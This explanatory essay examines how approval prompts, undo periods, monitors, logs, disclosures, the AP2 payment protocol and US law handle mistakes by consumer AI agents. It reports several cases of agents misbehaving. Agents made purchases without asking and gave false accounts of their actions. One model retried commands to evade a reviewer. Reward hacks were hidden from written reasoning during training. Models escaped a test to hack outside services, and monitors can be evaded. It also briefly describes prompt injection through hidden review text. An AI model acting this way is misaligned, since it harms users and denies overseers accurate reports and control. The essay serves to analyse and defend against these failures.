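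Most users of AI search don't click through to check an answer's sources. They may take more care when approving a payment, at least for the first few weeks, because it feels more serious than reading an answer.

More prompts give the user more chances to catch a mistake, but they can also wear the user out, which is often called approval fatigue. Suppose a mistake would be visible in two prompts instead of one, and the user has an independent 50% chance of noticing it each time. With r at 92%, the share of tasks that go wrong falls from 2.7% to 1.5%. If the extra prompt makes the user less attentive, so that u drops from 50% to 30%, the share is 2.6% and the second prompt barely helps. In practice the two chances also wouldn't be independent, because someone who overlooks a wrong date the first time will probably overlook it again.

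Better agents could make users less likely to catch mistakes. Suppose an early agent makes mistakes in 5% of tasks and a wary user notices 88% of them, so 0.6% of tasks go wrong. A later agent makes mistakes in only 1% of tasks, but its user has relaxed and notices half of them, so 0.5% of tasks go wrong. The user now worries less but is left with almost as many uncaught mistakes. That may be a fair trade for groceries, but it is a poor one if the remaining mistakes are expensive.

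Mowshowitz viewed Operator more favourably, expecting users who confirmed each important step to avoid mistakes at those steps at least as well as they would on their own. People do order the wrong thing without AI. But someone who picks the items knows what is in the basket, while someone who approves an agent's basket has to read it to find out. That takes little extra effort for a single restaurant booking, but much more for a weekly shop of 40 items.

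To measure u directly, researchers could plant mistakes in the proposals of a real shopping agent and count how many its users approve. The test would have to run for several weeks, since people would be at their most careful in a single laboratory session. It would also need to vary the wording of the prompts, because a low score might be due to the wording rather than the user.

### Eggs, twice

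In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen, for about $31 with delivery and fees, without asking for approval. In terms of the model, this was a failure of r, and a more attentive user would have made no difference. The mistake and the missing question may also have had the same cause, since an agent that interprets "find" as "buy" can easily treat the request as permission.

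In November 2026 another agent added 72 eggs to a user's shopping cart, according to *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026). The user, Matt Smith, who works at an investment firm, had given the agent a photo of a shopping list and later posted their exchange online. In it, the agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out." It first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, until Smith pointed out that the list had no such line.

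In Landymore's headline, the agent is to blame for the order, but according to the agent, Smith completed the checkout. If that is right, the approval step worked as designed and the mistake still got through. That account may be unreliable, because the agent had just given one false explanation. A shopper could plausibly miss four cartons of eggs in a full cart, though, since people look for what they asked for and the eggs were an addition.

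The same article mentions a man who said that Meta's Muse agent gave his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them to his door. By his account, this agent also failed to ask first. This case is the most serious of the three because no refund or cancellation can undo the disclosure of his address.

Anecdotes like these show how approval can fail but not how often, because people tend to post about mistakes like 72 unwanted eggs and not about correct orders. An accurate failure rate would require the number of orders and the number of complaints, and the companies that run the agents have published neither for consumer purchases.

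The cases show that no single fix prevents every mistake. Training an agent to ask more often would have helped Fowler but not Smith, who could already see the cart. A $100 spending cap would have allowed Fowler's purchase.

### Designs that need less attention

If users can't be relied on to read every prompt, designers can give them less to read by having software compare the planned action with the request and point out the differences. For the 72 eggs, ordinary software could have compared the cart with the list and shown "Not on your list: eggs, 72." The sushi agent could highlight the two differences from the original request, the later time and the $25 fee. This works only when the request is specific enough to compare with the result, so it would do little for "buy me something nice for dinner".

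Drafts help in a similar way, because the user sees the actual email or cart rather than a description of it. An agent can write an email without sending it, or fill a cart without placing the order. Users can also review several drafts at once when they have time. But a draft still depends on someone reading it, as the 72 eggs show.

An undo period moves the check to after the action. The agent might book the table at once and give the user an hour to cancel. If d is the chance that the user discovers a mistake and reverses it in time, the share of tasks with a lasting mistake becomes:

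e(1 − ru)(1 − d)

With e at 5%, r at 92%, and u and d both at 50%, this is about 1.4%, half the rate without the undo period. An undo period without confirmation would leave 2.5%, slightly better than confirmation alone, and wouldn't interrupt anyone. Users may also notice some mistakes more easily afterwards. For example, someone might overlook the wrong Friday in a prompt to confirm a dinner, but notice it when the dinner clashes with another event in their calendar.

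Undoing an action requires the other party's cooperation, though. A restaurant may charge for late cancellations, and a shop may already have packed the order. Recipients can't unread a message, so the agent's software could wait before sending it. The undo period then becomes a delay, which is fine for a thank-you note but awkward for a booking request when someone else might take the last table.

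Whether a mistake is reversible also depends on when someone finds it. Changing the date of a medication reminder takes seconds, but OpenAI counted the wrongly dated one among Operator's serious errors because it can cause harm if nobody notices before the dose is due. The two cases of bulk label removal are a problem of scale, since restoring one label is easy but restoring hundreds requires knowing where each one was. An agent that judges every click separately could classify both kinds of error as harmless.

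With that caveat, asking only before steps that are hard to reverse looks like the best use of users' limited attention. For example, Operator made five serious mistakes and eight easily reversed ones per 100 tasks. Suppose that u, the share of mistakes users notice, is 60% when the agent asks about everything and 90% when it asks only about serious matters (both values are invented).

| Policy | Serious mistakes that get through | Minor mistakes that get through |
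|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action that changes something | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Ask only before steps that are hard to reverse | 0.9 | 8.0 |

The second policy lets through about four more minor mistakes and prevents between one and two serious ones. It is better if a serious mistake does more than about three times as much harm as a minor one, which seems likely if the minor mistake is a misplaced calendar entry and the serious one is a private email sent to the wrong person. If users are equally attentive under both policies, the second policy's only advantage is that it saves them time.

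A company can also have a second model do some of the checking. OpenAI's auto-review, which began in its coding product, Codex, examines certain commands before they run. OpenAI reports that additional confirmation and automated review together made unwanted outcomes even rarer in its workplace tests. A reviewing model also avoids the fatigue that people can develop when they have to answer many prompts. But when OpenAI adapted auto-review for dots, it did slightly less well when it was unclear what the user had authorised, which is when a person's answer is most useful.

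The agent also has to accept a refusal. In tests based on office work and coding tools, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer's decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. The same problem could arise when a person refuses. For example, an agent might respond to a rejected egg order by submitting a slightly different one for approval, which the user wouldn't expect.

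## What can the company and outsiders see?

Approval prompts protect only the users who read them. The company that runs an agent can also check its work without involving the user, because every step passes through the company's software. Users see much less of the agent's activity, and outside researchers usually see none of it.

### Checks that don't depend on the user

Companies can log each trajectory, run automatic monitors that halt a task, release a product to a small group first, and review incidents afterward.

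| Check | What it could catch in the sushi booking | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory log | The step where the agent got the date wrong | What the restaurant wrote in its own diary |
| Automatic monitor | The agent accepting the $25 fee without asking | A poor choice of restaurant that broke no rule |
| Staged release | A fault that affects one booking in thousands | A fault that affects only people outside the first group |
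| Incident review | A shared cause behind many wrong bookings | Mistakes that nobody reports |

The other checks mostly depend on the log. If the agent books a table for the wrong Friday, the log shows the day of the request, the date the agent inferred and the date it submitted, but these entries aren't enough to determine which Friday the diner meant.

A monitor examines the trajectory while the task is running or soon afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things a monitor can detect, and explains that an alert can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. The monitor is now often a language model. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), such a monitor may review the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

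To prevent a mistake, the monitor has to intervene before the agent clicks "Complete booking". When an agent in ChatGPT products is about to send data from the conversation to a third party, one such check either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval, according to Blockchain News. This could keep the diner's phone number from an unrelated website, but it wouldn't catch a wrong date sent to the right restaurant.

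Other monitors work more slowly. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews their work within 30 minutes after they finish. A similar review of the sushi booking would come too late to stop it, but early enough for someone to cancel it before dinner.

OpenAI has published more about halting its research systems than its consumer products. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, explains the steps:

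1. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether it still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay comes from stored permissions that take time to update. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI has separate emergency measures for its public services, so the 35-second delay doesn't apply to a restaurant booking. However, an agent could easily submit a form in that time.

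False alarms limit how readily a company can halt consumer tasks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of tasks contain a serious mistake, and that a monitor flags 90% of those tasks and 2% of the others. In a million tasks it would raise 28,800 alarms, only 9,000 (31%) of them correct. Halting every flagged task would also stop 19,800 tasks with no serious mistake, such as restaurant bookings, and having people review every flagged task would take a large staff.

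A second monitor can filter out the first one's false alarms, but the two together miss more real problems. VentureBeat described a two-stage monitor in ChatGPT agent that looks for dangerous content, not booking errors. The first stage caught 96% of what it should have, and the second caught 84%. If the second figure covers only content that the first stage flagged, the two together caught about 81%.

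Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The estimate is for research systems, where OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Monitoring a short restaurant booking might take proportionately more or less computing power.

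### Learning from the first users

OpenAI first released dots, its always-on agents, only to subscribers on its Pro plan. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature used a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used it. About two months later, on 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan. Google could also learn from a smaller group first, because it offered Tasks in six countries before expanding to many more.

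A larger group of users is more likely to encounter rare faults. If a fault affects one booking in 10,000, the chance of at least one case is about 10% in 1,000 bookings and over 99% in 50,000. Somebody still has to notice the fault. The first users may also not be typical, because people who pay for an expensive plan may have more experience with agents and write clearer requests than those who join later.

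A company can also hold back a new model while launching a product on an older one. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched its Dots agents on the existing GPT-6 Astra less than a day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

Reviews after incidents can reveal causes that a single complaint wouldn't. If 20 diners reported bookings for the wrong Friday, engineers might find that all of them had sent their requests just after midnight, while the agent's clock was set to another time zone. The review would come too late for those diners, but the company could prevent the same error in later bookings.

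The best-documented reviews of 2026 concern research systems. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests (AISI, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Smaller errors in everyday use, such as a few wrong restaurant bookings, are unlikely to receive this kind of public review.

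### What the logs cost in privacy

The log of a sushi booking contains the diner's name and phone number, where they will be on Friday evening, and perhaps a friend's shellfish allergy. If the agent worked in a signed-in browser, screenshots could also include private emails. Neither the friend nor the people who wrote the emails agreed to have their information recorded.

Some staff may read such records. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent describes automated and human review to find users who break the company's rules. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes another approach for customers who don't want the company to retain their data, in which software analyses the content without giving staff access, discards it and keeps only narrowly defined signals about abuse.

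Discarding the record of an agent's steps protects privacy but removes evidence. A diner who discovers on Friday evening that the agent booked the wrong date would have no record to examine, and a signal designed to record abuse wouldn't explain an honest mistake. A company could instead delete the screenshots immediately but keep a short record of the date, party size, fee and approval until a week after the meal. It could then find out what the agent had booked, though not always why.

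### Is written reasoning a faithful record?

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can help explain the action. If an agent wrote "the fee is standard, so there's no need to ask" before accepting the $25 charge, an engineer would have a good idea of what to fix. But the written reasoning is also model output, and training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google found this out when a training penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns the training reward without doing the task as intended. For example, if training rewarded a booking agent for reaching a page with the word "confirmed" on it, the agent could earn the reward by booking any free table instead of the one the user asked for.

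Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more.

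In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages can't be applied to Gemini Tasks. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. An admission in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence of a shortcut, but its absence is only weak evidence that the agent behaved well. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

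Penalising actions can cause a related problem. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In a simple version, let g be the extra reward from breaking the rule, q the chance of detection and c the penalty. Breaking the rule pays on average when:

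g > qc

If the gain from breaking a rule is 1 and the penalty for being caught is 4, breaking it has a positive expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in four. Training can then teach the agent to avoid detection instead of following the rule. Baum argues that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often consumer agents learn to hide violations.

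Some reasoning may also never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

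How much this matters depends on where the evidence of a mistake is. Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. If the agent enters the wrong date for the sushi table, a monitor can find the error in the submitted form, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. But if the agent chose a restaurant only because it came first in a list, its actions might look the same as if it had compared every restaurant.

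Models also often suspect that they are being tested, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses. This lowers confidence in pre-release results, because a model may behave differently once in use.

### Why a progress summary is weaker evidence

Users often see a summary of an agent's work, such as "Compared restaurants and booked the best table", and in some products a second model writes that summary. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, it used a smaller model to summarise longer stretches of reasoning, as Willison noted. The smaller model could leave out a doubt or make a guess sound certain, and it could only work from what Claude 4 had written.

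The software that carries out each step writes the action log. If the agent submitted a form for 18 December, the log contains that date even if the agent's reasoning and the summary both contain "11 December". The log can still be incomplete, but the agent can't change an entry just by describing the action differently.

At the end of 2025, 10 of 30 leading AI agents gave users detailed action traces with visible reasoning, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Another six provided summarised reasoning without detailed traces.

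### What companies disclose

The AI Agent Index is the most systematic account of what companies publish about their agents. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates because they could act with some independence, were open to the public and had either many users or a prominent developer. Twelve are chat products, five are browser agents and 13 are business platforms.

For each agent, the researchers recorded 45 kinds of information from public sources, and at least one other person checked every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. They did not test the agents.

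| What the Index looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal safety results | None published for 25 of 30 agents |
| Tests by outsiders | Documented for three agents; no information for 23 |
| A safety document specific to the agent | Found for four agents |
| Results on capability benchmarks | Published for nine agents |
| All safety-related information | Missing from 135 of 240 entries |

A missing entry means the researchers found nothing public, so a company may have run tests and kept the results private. The data also stops at 31 December 2025, before Gemini Tasks and dots existed. The counts are good evidence of how little companies had disclosed by then, but they can't be used to rank today's products.

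The four agents with their own safety documents are ChatGPT agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and two that are mainly for programmers, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A model's test results don't cover the tools, memory and approval rules that a company adds to turn it into an agent. For example, a model that handles dates well can still book the wrong evening if the software around it gives it the wrong time zone.

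OpenAI publishes the most about the product itself. Besides its figures on confirmations, the ChatGPT agent card reports that the agent passed all eight manual tests of whether it would mistakenly share private data. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small. An agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time. OpenAI also reports tests of dots in its GPT-6 Astra card, although those tests simulated workplace tasks.

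Google publishes a long safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, with sections on cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and monitoring after launch. However, Technopolis News linked Tasks to a different model, called Hydrogen. Most of what Google has said about Tasks itself comes from launch announcements.

Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results, outside tests or benchmark scores for its Comet browser. They also found that Comet had no approval steps once a user had started a task. Most companies that don't develop leading models build their agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but safety documents for those models can't replace tests of a finished browser.

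### The missing figures

For consumer errands, none of the three companies has published the basic figures that an outsider would need to judge reliability in use.

| Missing figure | Why it would help | What makes it hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per thousand tasks, by type and severity | It would separate small nuisances from lost money | The company doesn't learn of every error |
| Reversals, such as cancellations and returns | Logs and partner companies already record many of them | People also change their minds |
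| Unwanted purchases per thousand orders | It measures the failure that worries many users most | Some users never complain |
| Share of mistaken proposals that users approve | It would measure how well approval steps work | Someone has to identify the mistakes independently |
| Tasks halted by monitors, with false alarms | It would show what the monitors add | A low number could mean few mistakes or a weak monitor |

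The rate at which customers undo an agent's actions would be more useful if it were compared with the rate at which they undo similar actions of their own. Suppose diners cancel 5% of the bookings an agent makes and 4% of similar bookings they make themselves. If the two groups of diners were alike, the extra percentage point would be a better estimate of the agent's mistakes than the full 5%.

Outsiders can't easily produce these figures. To be 95% confident that serious errors affect fewer than one task in 1,000, a tester would need to run about 3,000 tasks without finding a serious error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per attempt in ClawBench, so at that price the test would cost about $22,500, not including the cost of checking the results. The tester would have to start again after each major update, while the company collects results from real tasks every day.

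OpenAI left details of attacks out of the ChatGPT agent card to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers". Privacy is another good reason not to publish trajectories, since a person's appointments and purchases can identify them even in a log without names.

Neither security nor privacy justifies withholding totals. An attacker would learn little from knowing how many restaurant bookings per thousand had the wrong date, and the figure wouldn't identify any diner. Companies may also have commercial reasons to withhold totals. A company that counted its mistakes carefully could look worse than a competitor that counted only complaints, so each has little incentive to publish first unless they agree on common definitions or a law requires the figures.

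## Who is responsible when the agent gets it wrong?

When approval prompts and monitors fail to stop a wrong purchase, users in the United States will often bear the cost, because card rules protect them much better against thieves than against mistakes by software they chose to use.

Suppose a right-handed cook asks an agent to buy a sushi knife for under $150. Traditional sushi knives have a bevel on only one side, so makers sell separate versions for right-handed and left-handed cooks. The agent buys a left-handed one for $140. The order goes through several parties:

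1. The cook makes the request, having already given the agent a card or access to a shop account.
2. The AI company runs the agent, which picks the knife and submits the order.
3. The shop receives a valid order for a left-handed knife and ships one.
4. The card network, such as Visa, carries the payment request to the cook's bank and sets the rules for disputes.
5. The bank approves the payment and bills the cook.

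The shop can answer any complaint by saying that it sent the knife the agent ordered. The bank received the correct card details. The AI company's software made the mistake, but the company's terms may limit what the cook can recover. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability to American users at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

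The cook would probably send the knife back, and if the shop accepts returns, nobody has to decide who was at fault. But no general federal law requires American shops to take back goods that aren't defective, and with a restaurant's no-show fee there is nothing to return. The cook could then ask the bank to reverse the payment, known as a chargeback. The shop can contest it with evidence, and the card network's rules determine which side bears the loss.

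### Three ways to buy the wrong knife

| What went wrong | Example | Who seems most at fault | Why the cook may still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its instructions | The cook wrote "find me a sushi knife, but don't buy it" | The AI company | The agent had access to the card, and the shop couldn't see the instruction |
| The agent misread vague instructions | The cook wrote "get me a good sushi knife under $150" | Nobody clearly | A left-handed knife fits the request as written |
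| An attacker steered the agent | Hidden text in a review sent the agent to a fake shop | The attacker, who is unlikely to pay | The cook's own agent sent the payment |

If the cook could get the AI company's log, it would probably be enough to settle a dispute over whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but not one over what vague instructions meant. After a prompt injection, investigators would also need a copy of the page as it was when the agent read it.

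### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to give everyone involved in a purchase the same evidence of what a user authorised an agent to buy. It uses signed digital records called mandates. Anyone with the right public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the record was changed after signing. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since handed development of the specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in.

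AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, and to the firms that process the payment. Each can be "open", setting conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", covering one specific purchase.

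If the cook is available to approve the knife, the process goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each includes a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the cart.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the cook the purchase. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, so the language model can't change what appears on it.
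4. The cook approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the payment.
6. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against its own cart and requests payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart. The processor and the shop then each return a signed receipt.

If the cook will be away, they use the trusted surface to approve open mandates instead. These can list the permitted shops, acceptable items and price range, and they also identify the agent's signing key. When the agent finds a knife, it signs the closed mandates itself, and the shop and the wallet check that the purchase meets the cook's conditions. A shop that isn't sure it can meet them can require the cook to come back and confirm. The specification recommends making open mandates expire as soon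 as is practical, and the example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* expires after an hour.

| Record | Who signs it | What it helps to prove in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's record of the cart | The shop | Which goods and price the shop offered |
| Closed mandates, user present | The user, or the AI company on the user's behalf | That the user approved this purchase and this payment |
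| Open mandates | The user, or the AI company on the user's behalf | Which limits the user accepted |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent | That the agent chose this purchase under those limits |
| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | Whether each accepted or rejected the mandate |

In one version of the protocol, the trusted surface signs with the AI company's key because the user has no key. The signature is then only the company's assurance that the user approved. A bank might accept that, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and that company.

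Shops have to check mandates with ordinary software, which makes some mistakes easy to catch. Suppose an open Checkout Mandate requires R items in total, the cart contains C items, and at most M of them can be matched to the list. The cart passes only if

M = R = C

An extra carton of eggs raises C above R, so the shop should reject the cart. This would catch unrequested groceries in an order that the agent places alone. But if the user approves the full cart in person, the mandate proves that they approved the eggs.

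Bookings fit less well because the specification defines only two conditions for open Checkout Mandates, the permitted merchants and the permitted items. A restaurant could treat each evening's table as a separate item, or developers could add a condition for dates. Otherwise, the check wouldn't catch a table booked for the wrong Friday.

Few consumers can rely on any of this yet. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* places purchases made in the user's absence in "the near future" and distinguishes the protocol from Google's existing "Buy for me" checkout.

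### Why a signed record may not help the user

The agent drafts the mandates, and AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. In the knife example, the agent might draft an open mandate that lists three acceptable knives, one of them left-handed. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, but the cook may not notice "left-handed" in a product title. Every signature and check would then be valid, and the mandate would prove that the cook authorised a left-handed knife, which would favour the shop over the cook in a dispute.

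Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer, the AI company and the payment service may each have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Luitel wants the AI company to preserve the original request, turn it into limits that other systems can enforce, and get the user's approval before the agent starts. Each action would then need a separate check before it goes ahead.

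AP2 would help with the shirt. A shop that required a valid mandate would have rejected the order, because the user had never approved one. The protocol would help much less with the knife, because the misunderstanding came before the signature. Keeping the cook's original words alongside the mandate would at least let someone compare the two.

In AP2's documentation, Google says only that the protocol aims to provide evidence that "helps payment networks establish accountability and liability principles". The specification does not cover the details of dispute resolution. In a dispute, the card network could compare the signed mandate with the complaint, but it would still have to decide who pays.

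The networks are still working on how to share those facts. In September 2026 EMVCo, the technical body behind chip card standards, released a draft framework for agent payments for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised, information they don't routinely exchange today. Visa is building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls.

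American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). The article gives no conditions or limits, but it does suggest that card companies can cover such mistakes without waiting for new law, much as they cover fraud. As an invented example, if 1% of $50 purchases went wrong and nobody could recover the money, full cover would cost an average of 50 cents per purchase. It is harder to tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind, though a signed mandate would help.

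### US card rules and permission

American law gives cardholders strong protection against unauthorised payments, but the definition of "unauthorised" depends on whether the user gave someone else access.

| | Credit cards | Debit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E |
| Unauthorised use | Someone else uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the cardholder gets no benefit | Someone else starts the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer gets no benefit |
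| If a person with permission exceeds it | The cardholder is liable until they notify the card issuer | The consumer is liable until they notify the bank |
| Limit on the consumer's loss | $50 | $50 after prompt notice of a lost or stolen card, then up to $500, and possibly more if the consumer ignores a statement for 60 days |
| If the shop sends the wrong goods | The cardholder can dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days of the statement | The statute has no general equivalent |

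Apparent authority exists when a person's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone else may act for that person. The cook may create that impression by storing a card with an agent and connecting the agent to a shop, even if the cook privately told the agent not to buy.

Under the blunter debit rule, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access. In the official commentary's example, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the permission given. The consumer stays liable until they notify the bank, even if they have told the agent to stop.

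Both sets of rules were written for people, however, and it isn't obvious how they apply to software. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A bank can argue that the agent is only the cook's tool, so the cook made the payment and it can't be unauthorised. It can also argue that the AI company counts as the person who made the payment, and that the cook gave that company access. The cook's best reply is that permission to search didn't include permission to pay, and that both statutes make the bank prove authorisation.

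The billing-error rule won't help with the left-handed knife either, because the shop delivered what its customer's agent had agreed to buy. The rule would help if the shop had sent a different item from the one ordered.

Prompt injection is the most uncertain case. The commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery. An attacker can redirect an agent without obtaining either. The bank could argue that the cook's own software made the payment, and the cook could argue that the attacker made it through the software, but the text doesn't clearly support either argument.

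KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October 2026 that several banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, had urged customers to be careful about the permissions they give to shopping assistants. If a user authorised the AI to make purchases and it misinterpreted a request, the user may have to pay. Kiplinger compares the agent to someone who borrows a credit card and buys the wrong thing. Kiplinger's main source runs an identity-verification company, which gains from such worries, but the comparison matches the official commentary.

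A credit card is usually the safer choice for an agent's purchases, because the billing-error rule applies and the disputed money hasn't yet left the user's account.

### Can the user cancel the contract?

Card rules determine whether the bank must refund the cook. Contract law determines whether the cook owed the shop the money at all.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and it allows two such programs to form a contract even if no human knew about it. The drafters' comments treat the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let such programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt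 the definition.

The Act has a rule on errors that might help the cook. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can escape the consequences if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. For example, the rule could cover someone who typed 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page.

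The cook's case is the reverse, because the cook's own software made the mistake while dealing with the shop. A lawyer could argue that the rule still applies because a tool's mistake is its user's mistake. But the shop's website almost certainly displayed the order before the agent submitted it, which probably counts as a chance to correct it, even though no human was looking. The cook would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps one party when the other had no reason to suspect an error.

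### What Air Canada's chatbot settled

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

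Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

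The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, and some legislators have taken a similar approach. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Air Canada ran the chatbot, set the fares and took Moffatt's money, so the tribunal had only one company to consider. When the user's own agent buys something from a shop, two companies are involved. The shop that sold the knife told the cook nothing false, and the AI company ran the faulty software but didn't receive the $140. *Moffatt* would help the cook most if the agent had made a false statement, such as "this knife suits right-handed cooks", and the cook had relied on it when approving the order. If the agent simply chose badly, the cook would have to show that the AI company had promised, or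 owed, a certain standard of care.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even a perfectly accurate agent can get its user into a dispute if it enters a site whose owner doesn't allow it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon while the user is signed in. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. It also objected that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI, because Amazon could have blocked it if it had.

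Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation and obtained information, causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. It found that Amazon would probably win because users' permission didn't replace Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that an agent could break the law by entering an account even with the account owner's permission. The injunction never took full effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended it.

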